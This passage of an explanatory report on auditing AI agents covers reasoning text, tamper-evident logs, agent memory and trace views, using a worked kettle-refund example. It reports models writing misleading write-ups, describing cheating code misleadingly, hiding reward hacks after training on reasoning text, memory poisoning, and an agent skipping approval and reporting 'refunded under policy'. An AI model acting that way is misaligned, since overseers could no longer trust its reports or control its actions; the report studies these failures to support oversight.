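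The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" and that it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional. But a reader who checked every sentence would still have missed the main problem, because it lay in what the write-ups omitted.

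A convincing report can make a correct warning look like a mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a newer Claude model through tests that offer chances to cheat. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model described its work so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader. The grader was right, because the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described. The findings come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

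An agent's self-report is best treated as a list of claims to check. "Refunded under policy" contains two claims, that the shop paid a refund and that a policy allowed it. Checking the payment system confirms the refund, but checking the policy page shows that no policy allowed it.

### What reasoning text can and cannot show

In Epoch AI's test, the models' reasoning text revealed more than their write-ups. It showed that both models had recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5's reasoning described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). A passage like that is a strong lead because it shows an investigator which runs to compare, and the comparison can then confirm it without relying on the model's account.

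An omission from the reasoning text is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its reasoning text as output, so the text doesn't measure the computation that led to the answer. A later model in the Epoch AI test, GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the human method or that its own work built on an existing one. But it had searched the project's code for the method's abbreviation, "SDPO", which showed that it knew of the method.

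Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026 Google published an analysis of a run in which the training acted directly on a model's reasoning text. The analysis covers reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

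| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning text | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Searching this model's reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise also holds for the number of hacks, the silent ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Such wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning text from view, which supports the explanation that training on the text caused the drop. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so it is weak evidence of how often released models hide shortcuts, but it does show that training on reasoning text can have this effect.

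Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. A model with that ability could keep a subject out of its written reasoning if it had a reason to. The score doesn't show that it does so in ordinary work.

For the shop, this means keeping the reasoning text and reading it for leads, but never closing an investigation because the text looks innocent. It also means taking care with feedback in any further training, because an agent penalized for writing "I'll skip the approval" may still skip the approval without saying so.

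### A hash chain with three events

All of the checks so far assume that the record is still what its writer wrote. A hash chain lets a reader test that. Each line of the log contains an event and the hash of the line before it, so a change to one line no longer fits the next. As a formula,

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the event on line i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous line, ‖ means that one follows the other in a single text, and H computes the hash. The first line has no predecessor, so it carries zeros.

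Here are three events from the kettle run. Real hashes are much longer, commonly 64 characters, and these short ones are invented.

| Line | Event | Hash carried from the line before | Hash of this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read memory: "Refunds up to $100 need no approval" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $80, approval: none requested | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Closed case: "refunded under policy" | b94a | 20f6 |

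Now suppose an embarrassed employee opens the file and changes line 2 to "approval: supervisor". To verify the log, an auditor recomputes each hash and compares it with the one that the next line carries:

1. Line 1 still gives 7c1e, and line 2 carries 7c1e, so they match.
2. Line 2 now gives e35d, but line 3 carries b94a. Verification fails here.

The auditor knows that line 2 or the hash in line 3 has changed since the harness wrote them. The auditor can't tell from the failure what line 2 used to contain, so the shop needs another copy to restore it.

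An employee who understands the method can also replace b94a in line 3 with e35d, which gives line 3 a new hash, say 51c8. In a longer log, the employee would have to correct every later line too, but a short program can do that in moments. Every link then matches, and the change can be detected only if someone else recorded the original final hash, 20f6.

The last line has its own weakness, because no later line carries its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* by editing a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A plain chain exposed every edit except the one to the final event. Deletions gave the same result.

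### Signatures and outside anchors

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the harness signs the latest hash, an intruder who rebuilds the chain can't sign the new ending without the key. The key therefore has to be kept where the agent can't reach it, ideally on another machine. The shop that owns the key can still rewrite the record and sign it again, so in a dispute with a customer, the signature doesn't prove that the shop left the record unchanged.

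Anchoring makes it possible to detect tampering by the log's owner. At regular intervals, the shop gives the latest hash and the number of lines to someone outside its control, who stores them with the date. If the shop later rewrites line 2, the new chain ends in 51c8, which doesn't match the outsider's 20f6. The table shows whether verification exposes each attack. Its last column applies to lines written before the latest anchor.

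| Attack | Hash chain alone | With signed hashes | With an outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an old line and leave the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the last line, without the key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild the chain, without the key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild the chain, with the key | No | No | Yes |
| Cut off the newest lines and present an older signed ending | No | No | Yes |
| Show two parties different histories | No | Only if they compare copies | Yes, if both check the same anchor |
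| Never write the event | No | No | No |

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four kinds of anchor: a signed summary, a public log that only grows, a timestamping service and a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single company runs. They favour the blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party, because the other options require them to trust someone's key or service. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when an auditor has been chosen in advance. The kettle shop could get most of the benefit by sending the latest hash and line count to its outside accountant every night.

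The interval matters because anyone who controls the machine can still rewrite whatever has happened since the last anchor. At one event per second and one anchor per 100 events, that could be up to 100 seconds of history. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events at this interval would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten events on the cheaper network would cost about $23. These dollar figures are rough because the team measured the computing charge on a test network and assumed the prices.

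### Two current designs

Protection of this kind is still rare in research on agent traces. Wang and colleagues sort traces into logged, tamper-evident and attested (vouched for by a trusted component). None of the system descriptions they reviewed established that any trace was tamper-evident or attested. Some systems may have protections that their descriptions omit, and the review may have missed some systems because it selected its 71 works by following citations. The newer designs below fill part of the gap.

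| | Agent Flight Recorder | halo-record |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Research prototype, about 1,500 lines of code | Open-source package, about 5,300 lines |
| Events | Tool calls, approvals, delegated tasks and outside effects | Tool calls, model calls, data access, approvals |
| Content | Full content in separate, encrypted storage | Hashes and a redacted summary |
| Outside anchor | A public blockchain | A witness that stores the line count and latest hash |

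Agent Flight Recorder groups events into Merkle trees, with 100 events per tree in most of its tests. The recorder hashes each event, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It combines this hash with the previous group's hash and publishes the result. To prove that the kettle payment was in a group of 100, the shop only has to show the payment's record and seven hashes, so the auditor learns nothing about the other 99 events. The shop can also hand over the decryption key for one event at a time.

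In the tests, the plain chain missed an edit to the final event, but the tree exposed it because the recorder had already stored that event's hash there. Only the blockchain anchor exposed all ten attempts to present a second version of history. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. The attacks and nearly all of the events were artificial, and Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test signed summaries or timestamping services. The added time is small enough that speed is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

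halo-record is simpler to adopt. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reports that its developer, Brian Kuan, built it for companies that sell agents and have to answer customers' questions about them. It takes one line of code to add, and a customer can verify the file without a key or an account. Zorz is clear about the limit of a chain that the seller holds: "Delete the embarrassing Tuesday", rebuild the chain, and the file still passes. Only an outside witness prevents that, and Kuan plans to fund the project by running one as a service. Kuan also says that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

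For the kettle refund, Agent Flight Recorder would be more useful to an investigator than halo-record. It has fields for the policy version, the result of the policy check and the human approval, so the record could show that the approval was missing. It deliberately leaves out reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because the format varies between providers. With halo-record, the shop would need to keep the full content elsewhere, since a redacted summary might not include the wording of the $100 rule. For a shop that only wants to show customers that it hasn't edited its log, halo-record with an outside witness would probably be enough.

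### What a sealed record leaves unproved

None of these methods shows that the log contains every event. A witness that stores the line count can reveal that someone later deleted a line, but not that an action was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limit of their system and suggest running the harness inside protected hardware, which can produce a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off the logging. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes a similar combination of logging and protected hardware. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though an agent might still find a route that doesn't pass through the protected program. The practical way to check for missing actions is still to compare the log with the payment system's records.

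A chain also preserves false statements. If the shop had sealed the kettle run, every hash would match, but the log would still contain the false entry "refunded under policy". If an intruder takes control of the machine, the recorder will seal whatever the intruder feeds it. The anchor holds only a hash, so if the shop loses the log, the anchor can prove that a record once existed but can't restore it. The shop therefore needs a copy of the log on another machine.

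A valid chain also doesn't show that anyone has looked at it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could deposit money that outsiders may claim by proving a record is fraudulent, which would give people a reason to run the checks. This might help uncover altered logs, but nobody altered the kettle log. The missing approval will go unnoticed until a person reads line 2 and asks who allowed the payment.

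## Making an agent's memory inspectable

If a supervisor notices the kettle refund and approves it afterwards, the $100 rule and the entry from step 11 will both still be in the agent's memory when the next complaint arrives. A trace shows how one run used an entry, but the shop needs a view of the memory itself to find out where the entry came from, which other runs it affected and whether it has been deleted.

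### Forms of memory

Agents store information in four main forms, and many products combine them.

| Form | Example | Easy to inspect | Hard to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The $100 rule | The current wording | Why the agent saved it |
| Searchable past conversations | Old complaints that the agent can look up | The original words | Which passages a search will find |
| Files the agent edits | A text file of shop rules | The whole file, in any text editor | Which lines the agent follows |
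| Generated summaries | A paragraph about a regular customer | The summary | What the model left out |

An agent may save a memory entry because a user asks it to remember something, or it may do so unprompted. *SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which every write records the type of change (such as adding, replacing, merging or archiving), the entry it affects, the new content and the agent's reason. The reason is a self-report, but the other fields let a reader follow the changes. The system also keeps the original conversations in a read-only store, so a bad rewrite can't destroy them.

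In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) go further and link each statement in the agent's notes to the original record behind it, with the date of the event. Before accepting an edit, ordinary software checks that the original records are unchanged and that every link points to an existing record. These checks catch broken links but not notes that misreport their sources. Keeping the original records helps the agent as well as the auditor. The agent's accuracy on questions about long conversations fell more when it lost access to those records than when it lost the notes.

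The next operation is merging, in which software decides whether a new entry repeats, updates or contradicts an old one. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe the rule they designed for Lita, a companion chatbot. Each observation about a user's habits starts with a confidence of 0.3. A matching observation raises the existing entry's confidence by 0.1, and a contradicting one lowers it by 0.15.

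At retrieval, the agent or the harness selects entries for the model's input by searching for related text or by ranking. Lita's harness supplied the two highest-confidence observations from each of four categories. Deletion, the last operation, may erase an entry, archive it or only hide it from retrieval. A copy may also survive in an old conversation or a summary. Researchers have studied deletion and repair less than the earlier operations. *Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works on agents' lasting state and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving it than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

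### Five questions about the refund rule

A useful memory view answers five questions about any entry. For the refund rule, the answers would look like this:

| Question | Answer for the $100 entry | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored? | The $100 rule, and a later entry that says "no approval needed" | The text of every entry, file and summary |
| Where did it come from? | The shop's policy page, as the agent read it on April 3 | A link to the session and to that version of the page |
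| When did it change? | The entry never changed, but the policy did, in summer | The history of the entry and of its source |
| Which actions used it? | The kettle refund, and every other run that received the entry | A list of runs, searchable by entry |
| Did deletion work? | Nobody has deleted it, and deleting it alone would leave the later entry | A search for copies, and a test of the agent's behaviour |

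The third answer is the easiest to misread, because an entry that has stayed the same for six months looks dependable even if its source has changed. The view should therefore show, side by side, the dates when the entry and its source each last changed.

The shop can answer the fourth question from records it already has. Each event in its log lists the memory entries the agent had read, so a search for this entry's number, mem-017, returns every run that received it. Some of those runs will be correct, such as a $30 refund within both the old limit and the new one.

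### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

The companies' documentation describes parts of such a view. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* each cover a whole system. Google covers the subject in several pages, including *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* for personal accounts and *Configure personalization and memory* for Gemini Enterprise, its business product. The features vary by plan and region.

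| Stage | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Saved memories or a summary, depending on the version | A list of topics | Information the user saves in settings; a list of saved memories in Gemini Enterprise |
| Merging and updating | The current text, and a version history on some plans | The current text of each topic | The current list in Gemini Enterprise |
| Retrieval | "Sources" under some replies | Searches of past chats, with links to them | References to connected sources, when Gemini supplies them |
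| Deletion | Separate controls for memories, chats, files and connected apps | Separate controls for topics and chats | Controls for chats and stored activity |

Users can more easily see what these products have stored than how the products use it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may omit details and that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Claude displays a search of past chats as a tool call, but Anthropic's help page describes no similar marker for an answer that draws on a stored topic. Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected sources, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't, but such an explanation is the agent's self-report.

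These controls are also designed for the individual user. Anthropic says that when a company uses Claude, the owners of the company's account can't view an employee's individual memories, and the audit log doesn't record employees' changes to them. Exports do include memory entries. If an employee's assistant had learned the $100 rule, the company could find the rule in an export but couldn't tell from the audit log who had edited it.

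### What a list of memories leaves out

Even a product's full list may not cover everything it can recall. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five commercial products in June and July 2026. They distinguish visible memory, which the product shows its user, from internal memory, which it stores without showing. Their method had four steps:

1. They invented two people and wrote about 83 facts for each, from diet to medical history, using unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess.
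2. They worked the facts into ordinary conversations, without asking the product to remember anything.
3. They deleted the conversations and left the saved memory in place.
4. They compared the facts on the product's memory page with its answers to a general question ("What do you remember about me?") and to a specific question about each fact.

The table shows the percentage of facts that each method found.

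| Product | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more than the memory page did. In some cases, asking a product in general what it remembers is even less reliable than checking its memory page. Claude's memory page exactly matched its answers to specific questions, but its general answer contained less than a quarter as many facts.

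The researchers couldn't look inside the products, so they inferred internal memory from the answers. A product that was slow to erase old conversations would give the same result as one with a hidden store. Either way, the user has the same practical problem, because the product can repeat a fact that its memory page doesn't list. The researchers also used only free accounts and two invented people, and the products have changed since.

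A complete list would have a different weakness, because it would leave out entries the software had discarded. Ikeda and Ishikawa found this when they audited Lita after nine colleagues had used it for about a month. Each colleague could run a command to list what Lita had stored about them.

| Part of Lita's memory | Entries written | Entries kept | Did merging work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Yes |
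| Observations of users' habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Lita's notes about itself | 184 | 50 | No |

The merging rule had never run for the last two. To compare entries, the software split them into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single word. Every confidence score stayed at 0.3. Because the scores were all the same, a full store discarded its oldest entries, which hurt the most active users most. The store kept 12 of 61 observations for the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 for the person who talked to it least.

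The users had little chance of noticing the loss. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the store behind that understanding had lost nearly three quarters of its observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check a claim when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or in the users themselves. For example, anyone who reads the messages can check that Lita talks about sounds about five times as often as its users do. But users can't check a claim like "I have built up an understanding of you", because it depends on software they can't see. They may notice when Lita recalls or forgets something, but discarding hundreds of observations has no visible effect.

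The ratings come from a few of the researchers' colleagues, who answered anonymously, so nobody could compare a person's ratings with that person's records. The fault is certain because it appears in both the code and the logs. Lita still had 106 observations to work with, so it may have understood its users in some other way.

Even with the merging rule repaired, it would have been hard to decide which notes were redundant. Two members of the research team judged whether one note made the other redundant in 100 pairs of Lita's notes, and they agreed on 58 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. If people can't agree on what is redundant, software should keep the originals when it merges notes. A memory view should also show how many entries the agent has written, merged and discarded, because a list of the remaining entries can't reveal a failure like Lita's.

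### From Memory Sandbox to MemoSync

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to give users direct control of a chatbot's memory. It treated memories as objects that users could view, change, summarise and share between conversations. This helps with the first of the five questions and lets users correct errors, but it does not show which memories affected a particular answer.

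Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address that problem for programming agents in *MemoSync*. They interviewed 12 developers, seven of whom had tried to check an agent's memory by asking it to repeat what it remembered. Ten usually looked at memory only after something had gone wrong. One opened an agent's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

MemoSync involves the developer at four points. Before the agent starts, the system proposes new entries and flags old ones that look outdated, duplicated or contradictory, and it saves only the changes the developer approves. It then lists the entries it plans to give the agent, with the expected use of each, so that the developer can add or remove some. While the agent works, it cites entries in its text, and the developer can stop it at a citation that looks wrong. Afterwards, an audit gives every entry one of four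 verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | A possible case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped | The entry changed what the agent did | The $100 rule leads to a payment without approval |
| Violated | The agent didn't follow the entry | A rule requires a photograph, and the agent pays without one |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the task called for the entry | A rule about wholesale orders |
| No visible effect | The result shows no sign of the entry | A preference for short replies, when the reply would have been short anyway |

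Each verdict also carries a label for its source. A "self-reported" verdict rests on the agent's own citations, and an "audit-found" verdict comes from a separate check of the whole exchange. The check can catch a broken rule that the agent never mentioned. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a stored rule requires prices to be whole numbers of cents, and the agent records $12.50 as 12.5. The audit marks the rule as violated and points to the line.

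The auditor is less independent than the label suggests. It is a copy of the same conversation, running on the same agent software, so it may repeat the agent's misunderstandings. It would also miss the problem with the kettle, because it tests whether the agent obeyed its memory, and the agent did follow the $100 rule. The audit would mark the rule as "shaped", with no violation. MemoSync's check for outdated entries might miss the problem too, because it compares entries with one another and with the conversation, and neither contained the new policy.

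Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people, 44 in each of three groups. Everyone used the same programming agent to build parts of two rental websites, in four sessions that took a median of 131 minutes in total. One group used MemoSync. The second had automatic memory, which they could view as a summary and change by asking the agent. The third shared an editable text file with the agent.

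| Measure | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well stored text matched what the participant wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Average error in judging how far the agent had applied an entry (1–5 scale) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Times each participant inspected memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The third row is the best evidence that the view helps people understand how the agent uses its memory. An AI model compared participants' judgements with the finished code, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of the items they checked. Participants who had seen citations and verdicts had about half as much error as the others. They also inspected memory far more often without reporting a heavier workload, probably because the system showed them entries when those entries were relevant.

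The first row is weaker evidence because MemoSync's users had already approved the entries they were later asked about, so they were likely to find them acceptable. When the measure also counted whether an entry applied to the right project or session, MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant. A related measure of how accurately people knew the agent's memory is flawed because the right answer was always the top of the scale, so someone who trusted the system blindly would have scored 100%.

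Inspection probably doesn't fully explain the higher task scores. MemoSync already scored higher in the first session, when the agent had no earlier session to remember, and it also chose and prepared its entries differently. The study therefore supports MemoSync as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting people see the memory.

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One handed over a task, went to write a paper and came back to find that the audit had flagged an entry the agent hadn't followed. Six gave the agent a larger share of the work as the week went on, though the study didn't measure whether the agent's performance justified this. Some asked for fewer approval requests on simple matters, which is reasonable because a person who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

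### Testing whether an entry mattered

The verdict "shaped" is still an interpretation of text, and an agent can cite an entry that had no effect on its choice. The trace would look the same whether the entry caused the kettle agent to pay $80 without approval or the agent would have done so anyway.

An influence test settles the question by rerunning the case many times with the entry and many times with it removed or changed. The size of the effect is the difference between two rates:

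effect = P(action | entry present) − P(action | entry removed)

Suppose the shop runs the kettle case 20 times with each of four versions of its memory. The results below are invented.

| Version of the entry | Runs that paid $80 without approval |
|---|---|
| Original, with a limit of $100 | 19 of 20 |
| Entry removed | 4 of 20 |
| Limit changed to $90 | 18 of 20 |
| Limit changed to $70 | 1 of 20 |

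The entry's effect is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. With 20 runs per condition, the true figure probably lies between 0.55 and 0.95, which is precise enough to say that the entry mattered. In the last two rows, the agent pays when the stored limit is above $80 and mostly stops when it is below. This shows that the agent uses the number and doesn't just react to the presence of a refund rule, which removing the entry couldn't tell us.

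Duplicate entries can hide each other's effect on what an agent does. From step 11 onwards, the agent's memory contains two entries that say no approval is needed. If the shop investigates a November refund by removing only one, the other may lead to the same payment, and each would seem harmless when tested alone, so the shop should also test removing both. It should check what the agent read in their place, too, because a system that always supplies a fixed number of entries will replace the removed ones with the next ones. The shop must run the test on the memory as it was on the day of the refund, which is another reason to keep old versions.

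Users of consumer products can try a rougher version by asking the same question with memory on and off. Claude lets users turn memory off before the first message of a chat, and ChatGPT offers temporary chats that don't use existing memories. Gemini has a similar switch, but Google warns that the earlier part of a chat still counts as context if someone uses the switch partway through, so it is better to start a new chat. This comparison shows whether memory as a whole changed the answer, but not which entry did.

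An influence test doesn't show that an entry was right. For that, the shop still has to compare the entry with the policy page.

### Stale and planted entries

The simplest protection against stale rules is not to store them. In SelfMem, the agent can keep lasting information such as preferences in memory and look up exact or changing details when it needs them. The shop's agent could remember that refunds have an approval limit and where the limit is listed, then open the policy page for each refund. This adds a step each time, but that is a much smaller problem than paying out under the wrong rule.

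When the agent does need a stored copy, the entry should include the version of its source. If the refund rule came from version 6 of the policy and the current version is 7, the harness can withhold the entry or mark it as outdated before the model reads it. A fact such as a customer's address has no version number, so the shop has to rely on a review date.

Deleting entries by age is less precise. Anthropic says that in some organisations that use Claude, a memory entry is deleted if nobody has updated it within the organisation's chat retention period. A 90-day limit would have removed the April rule before October. But it would also remove correct rules that nobody had needed to change, and keep a new entry even if the policy changed the day after the agent wrote it.

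False entries can also come from outside content such as web pages, emails and attachments. If an agent saves a statement from one of them as a fact, it may treat that statement as the shop's own knowledge in later runs. *Always-On Agents* notes that an entry planted in an ordinary session can take effect long after that session has ended. By then, the conversation a supervisor sees may contain nothing suspicious.

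FORGETMENOT shows how readily products store facts from text that a user only wanted help with. In a second version of the test, the researchers pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts, up from 39.8% in ordinary conversations, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. The pasted facts were true of the invented users, so this tested unwanted storage rather than an attack, but a false statement could enter memory the same way.

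The source link is the main defence here as well. The harness should record that a statement came from a customer's attachment and never let such an entry change a limit or permission. A person should approve any new rule from outside the shop before it takes effect. When someone finds a planted entry, the shop has to follow its links forward to every summary and later entry the agent made from it, because deleting only the original leaves those in use.

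### Checking that deletion worked

Removing information from an AI product can take several steps. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to check archived chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a conversation in Claude doesn't delete the memory entries made from it. Google lets users delete their stored Gemini activity.

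Jarin and colleagues tested whether such steps work by deleting all the chats and memories they could, waiting 48 hours and asking about each fact again. The table gives the percentage of answers to specific questions that still revealed the deleted fact.

| Product | After ordinary conversations | After pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 17.8 |
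| Claude | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Some information could remain despite a zero here. When the researchers used indirect requests, such as tasks that needed the fact, Gemini revealed some facts from ordinary conversations too. The option to delete all memories was missing from the researchers' accounts, so they followed Google's alternative instructions.

OpenAI says that deletion can take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so some of the facts might have been gone by a later test. Repeating the test after 31 days would help to distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The repeat test should include a new account that has never held the facts, because a model asked about somebody's diet will sometimes guess correctly.

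The shop can test its own agent more thoroughly because it controls the memory store. After deleting the $100 rule and the entry from step 11, it should search the remaining entries, files and summaries for the same claim in other words, then rerun the kettle case several times. If the agent still pays $80 without asking, either a copy has survived or the behaviour has another cause, and the influence test can help tell which.

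Deleting a memory does not remove copies the agent has already sent, such as those in an email recipient's inbox. When Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to send messages, 59 of the facts, including a home address and medical details, each appeared in at least one message, although nobody had supplied them in that session. The list of actions that used an entry should therefore also show where its contents have gone.

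Keeping a good history conflicts with deletion. To explain the kettle refund next year, the shop needs the old wording of the rule, the dates and the runs that read it. But if the agent had recorded a customer's illness and the customer asked the shop to erase that information, a version history with the full text would still contain it. MemoSync's archive has this problem because entries that a developer retires can still be restored.

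The shop should treat correction and erasure as separate operations. When it corrects a business rule, it can keep every version, because the rule contains nothing private. When it erases personal information, it should remove the text from the entry, its history, the summaries and the stored traces. It should keep only a short record of the entry's number, the dates, the reason for deletion and the runs that used it. A later investigator can then see that an entry influenced a decision, but not what the entry contained. That loss is sometimes serious, such as when a customer disputes the decision, so the shop should settle any open complaint before erasing the evidence, as far as the law allows.

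Storing less avoids much of this conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists details that Claude doesn't keep, such as government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even when a user has allowed sensitive topics. A refund agent could have a similar list. It needs to remember that a customer's photograph showed a cracked kettle, but not what else was in the kitchen.

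## Turning a trace into a view people can use

A supervisor at the shop can now open a protected log and a full history of the agent's memory. But to settle a question about one refund, the supervisor still has to find the few relevant lines among everything the harness saved.

*HANSEL*, a June 2026 study of web agents, measures how much of a trace is irrelevant to such a question. Two researchers read the traces of 96 tasks and marked each step that a person would need in order to check how the agent reached its answer. The agents took an average of 12.26 steps per task, of which only 3.09 counted as evidence. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Marking the traces took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per short run. The traces came from older models that got about 40% of their tasks right, so the proportion may differ for current agents.

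Search doesn't solve the problem. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a tool for debugging programming agents, notes that existing log viewers offer search and filters but still display one long sequence of events. A supervisor who searches the kettle trace for "refund" will get back most of its twelve steps, and a supervisor who doesn't suspect the memory entry has no reason to search for it.

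Reading a trace from the end is also unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by programming agents in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A useful view therefore has to let people trace the result back to the first error.

### Selecting the evidence

The HANSEL researchers built a tool, also called HANSEL, that does some of this selection automatically. It works in four stages:

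1. It converts the trace into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. It gives a language model the user's request, the agent's answer and the list of visits, and asks which visits and passages the answer relied on. The instructions tell the model to leave out abandoned plans and blocked pages.
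4. It opens each selected page live, replays the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices, and highlights the selected passages in red.

Without the last stage, the user would have a list of links, which usually open a site's default page. In the paper's main example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent correctly sets the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park. On the restored page, the user can see the wrong location in the search box, correct it and get the right list without repeating the rest of the search.

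The researchers compared the tool's selections with their own labels. Of the pages it selected, 80.2% were evidence (precision), and it found 86.3% of all the evidence pages (recall). That is about 182 correct selections, 45 unnecessary pages and 29 missed ones. Some of the unnecessary pages were related to the task but hadn't contributed to the answer. The model also sometimes treated its own reasoning as page content and selected text that wasn't visible on the page. Missing a page is a worse error than including an unnecessary one, because readers can't tell from the screen that a page is missing.

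The recall figure covers only pages that the agent visited. In the kettle run, the agent never opened the policy page, so even a perfect version of HANSEL would not show it. But the tool can reveal when an agent has no evidence at all. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a Philadelphia museum, wrote in its reasoning that it was "answering using domain knowledge". An empty evidence screen would show the user that the agent had not looked anything up.

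To test the tool, the researchers asked 14 people to check eight agent answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the answer and its source links. Both interfaces also offered the full trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could accept or replace each one.

| Measure | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly answered tasks | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
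| Correct final answers | 46 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Confidence in the final answer (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is convincing, and it stays about the same when wrong answers are included. Participants using HANSEL finished half of their correct tasks without leaving the tool, while those using the ordinary interface nearly always opened a separate browser, often to repeat the agent's search.

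The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The paper's test, which accounts for differences between tasks and between participants, found no significant effect (p = 0.29). The reported figures are compatible with anything from HANSEL halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by seven, so the study was too small to show whether HANSEL improves accuracy.

The rise in confidence is a reason for caution, because participants using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time when the agent was wrong. Some had used the evidence pages to start their own check. Others had confirmed that the agent took the expected steps and accepted its answer without looking closely at whether those steps were right. People may check less carefully at work than in the study, where a researcher was watching and had asked for correct answers.

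### Five views of the same run

HANSEL suits tasks that end in an answer someone can check. Peng and Li instead worried that an agent might finish its task and also do things nobody noticed. Of the 16 people they interviewed, 14 had started using such agents because of pressure or social influence, and few had weighed the risks first. Twelve did not clearly understand what a "skill" (an add-on that gives the agent new abilities) could do on their computer. Several doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything it had installed.

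Peng and Li also showed the interviewees rough sketches of possible audit views. The resulting design, AgentTrace, has five linked views, one for each part of the trace model:

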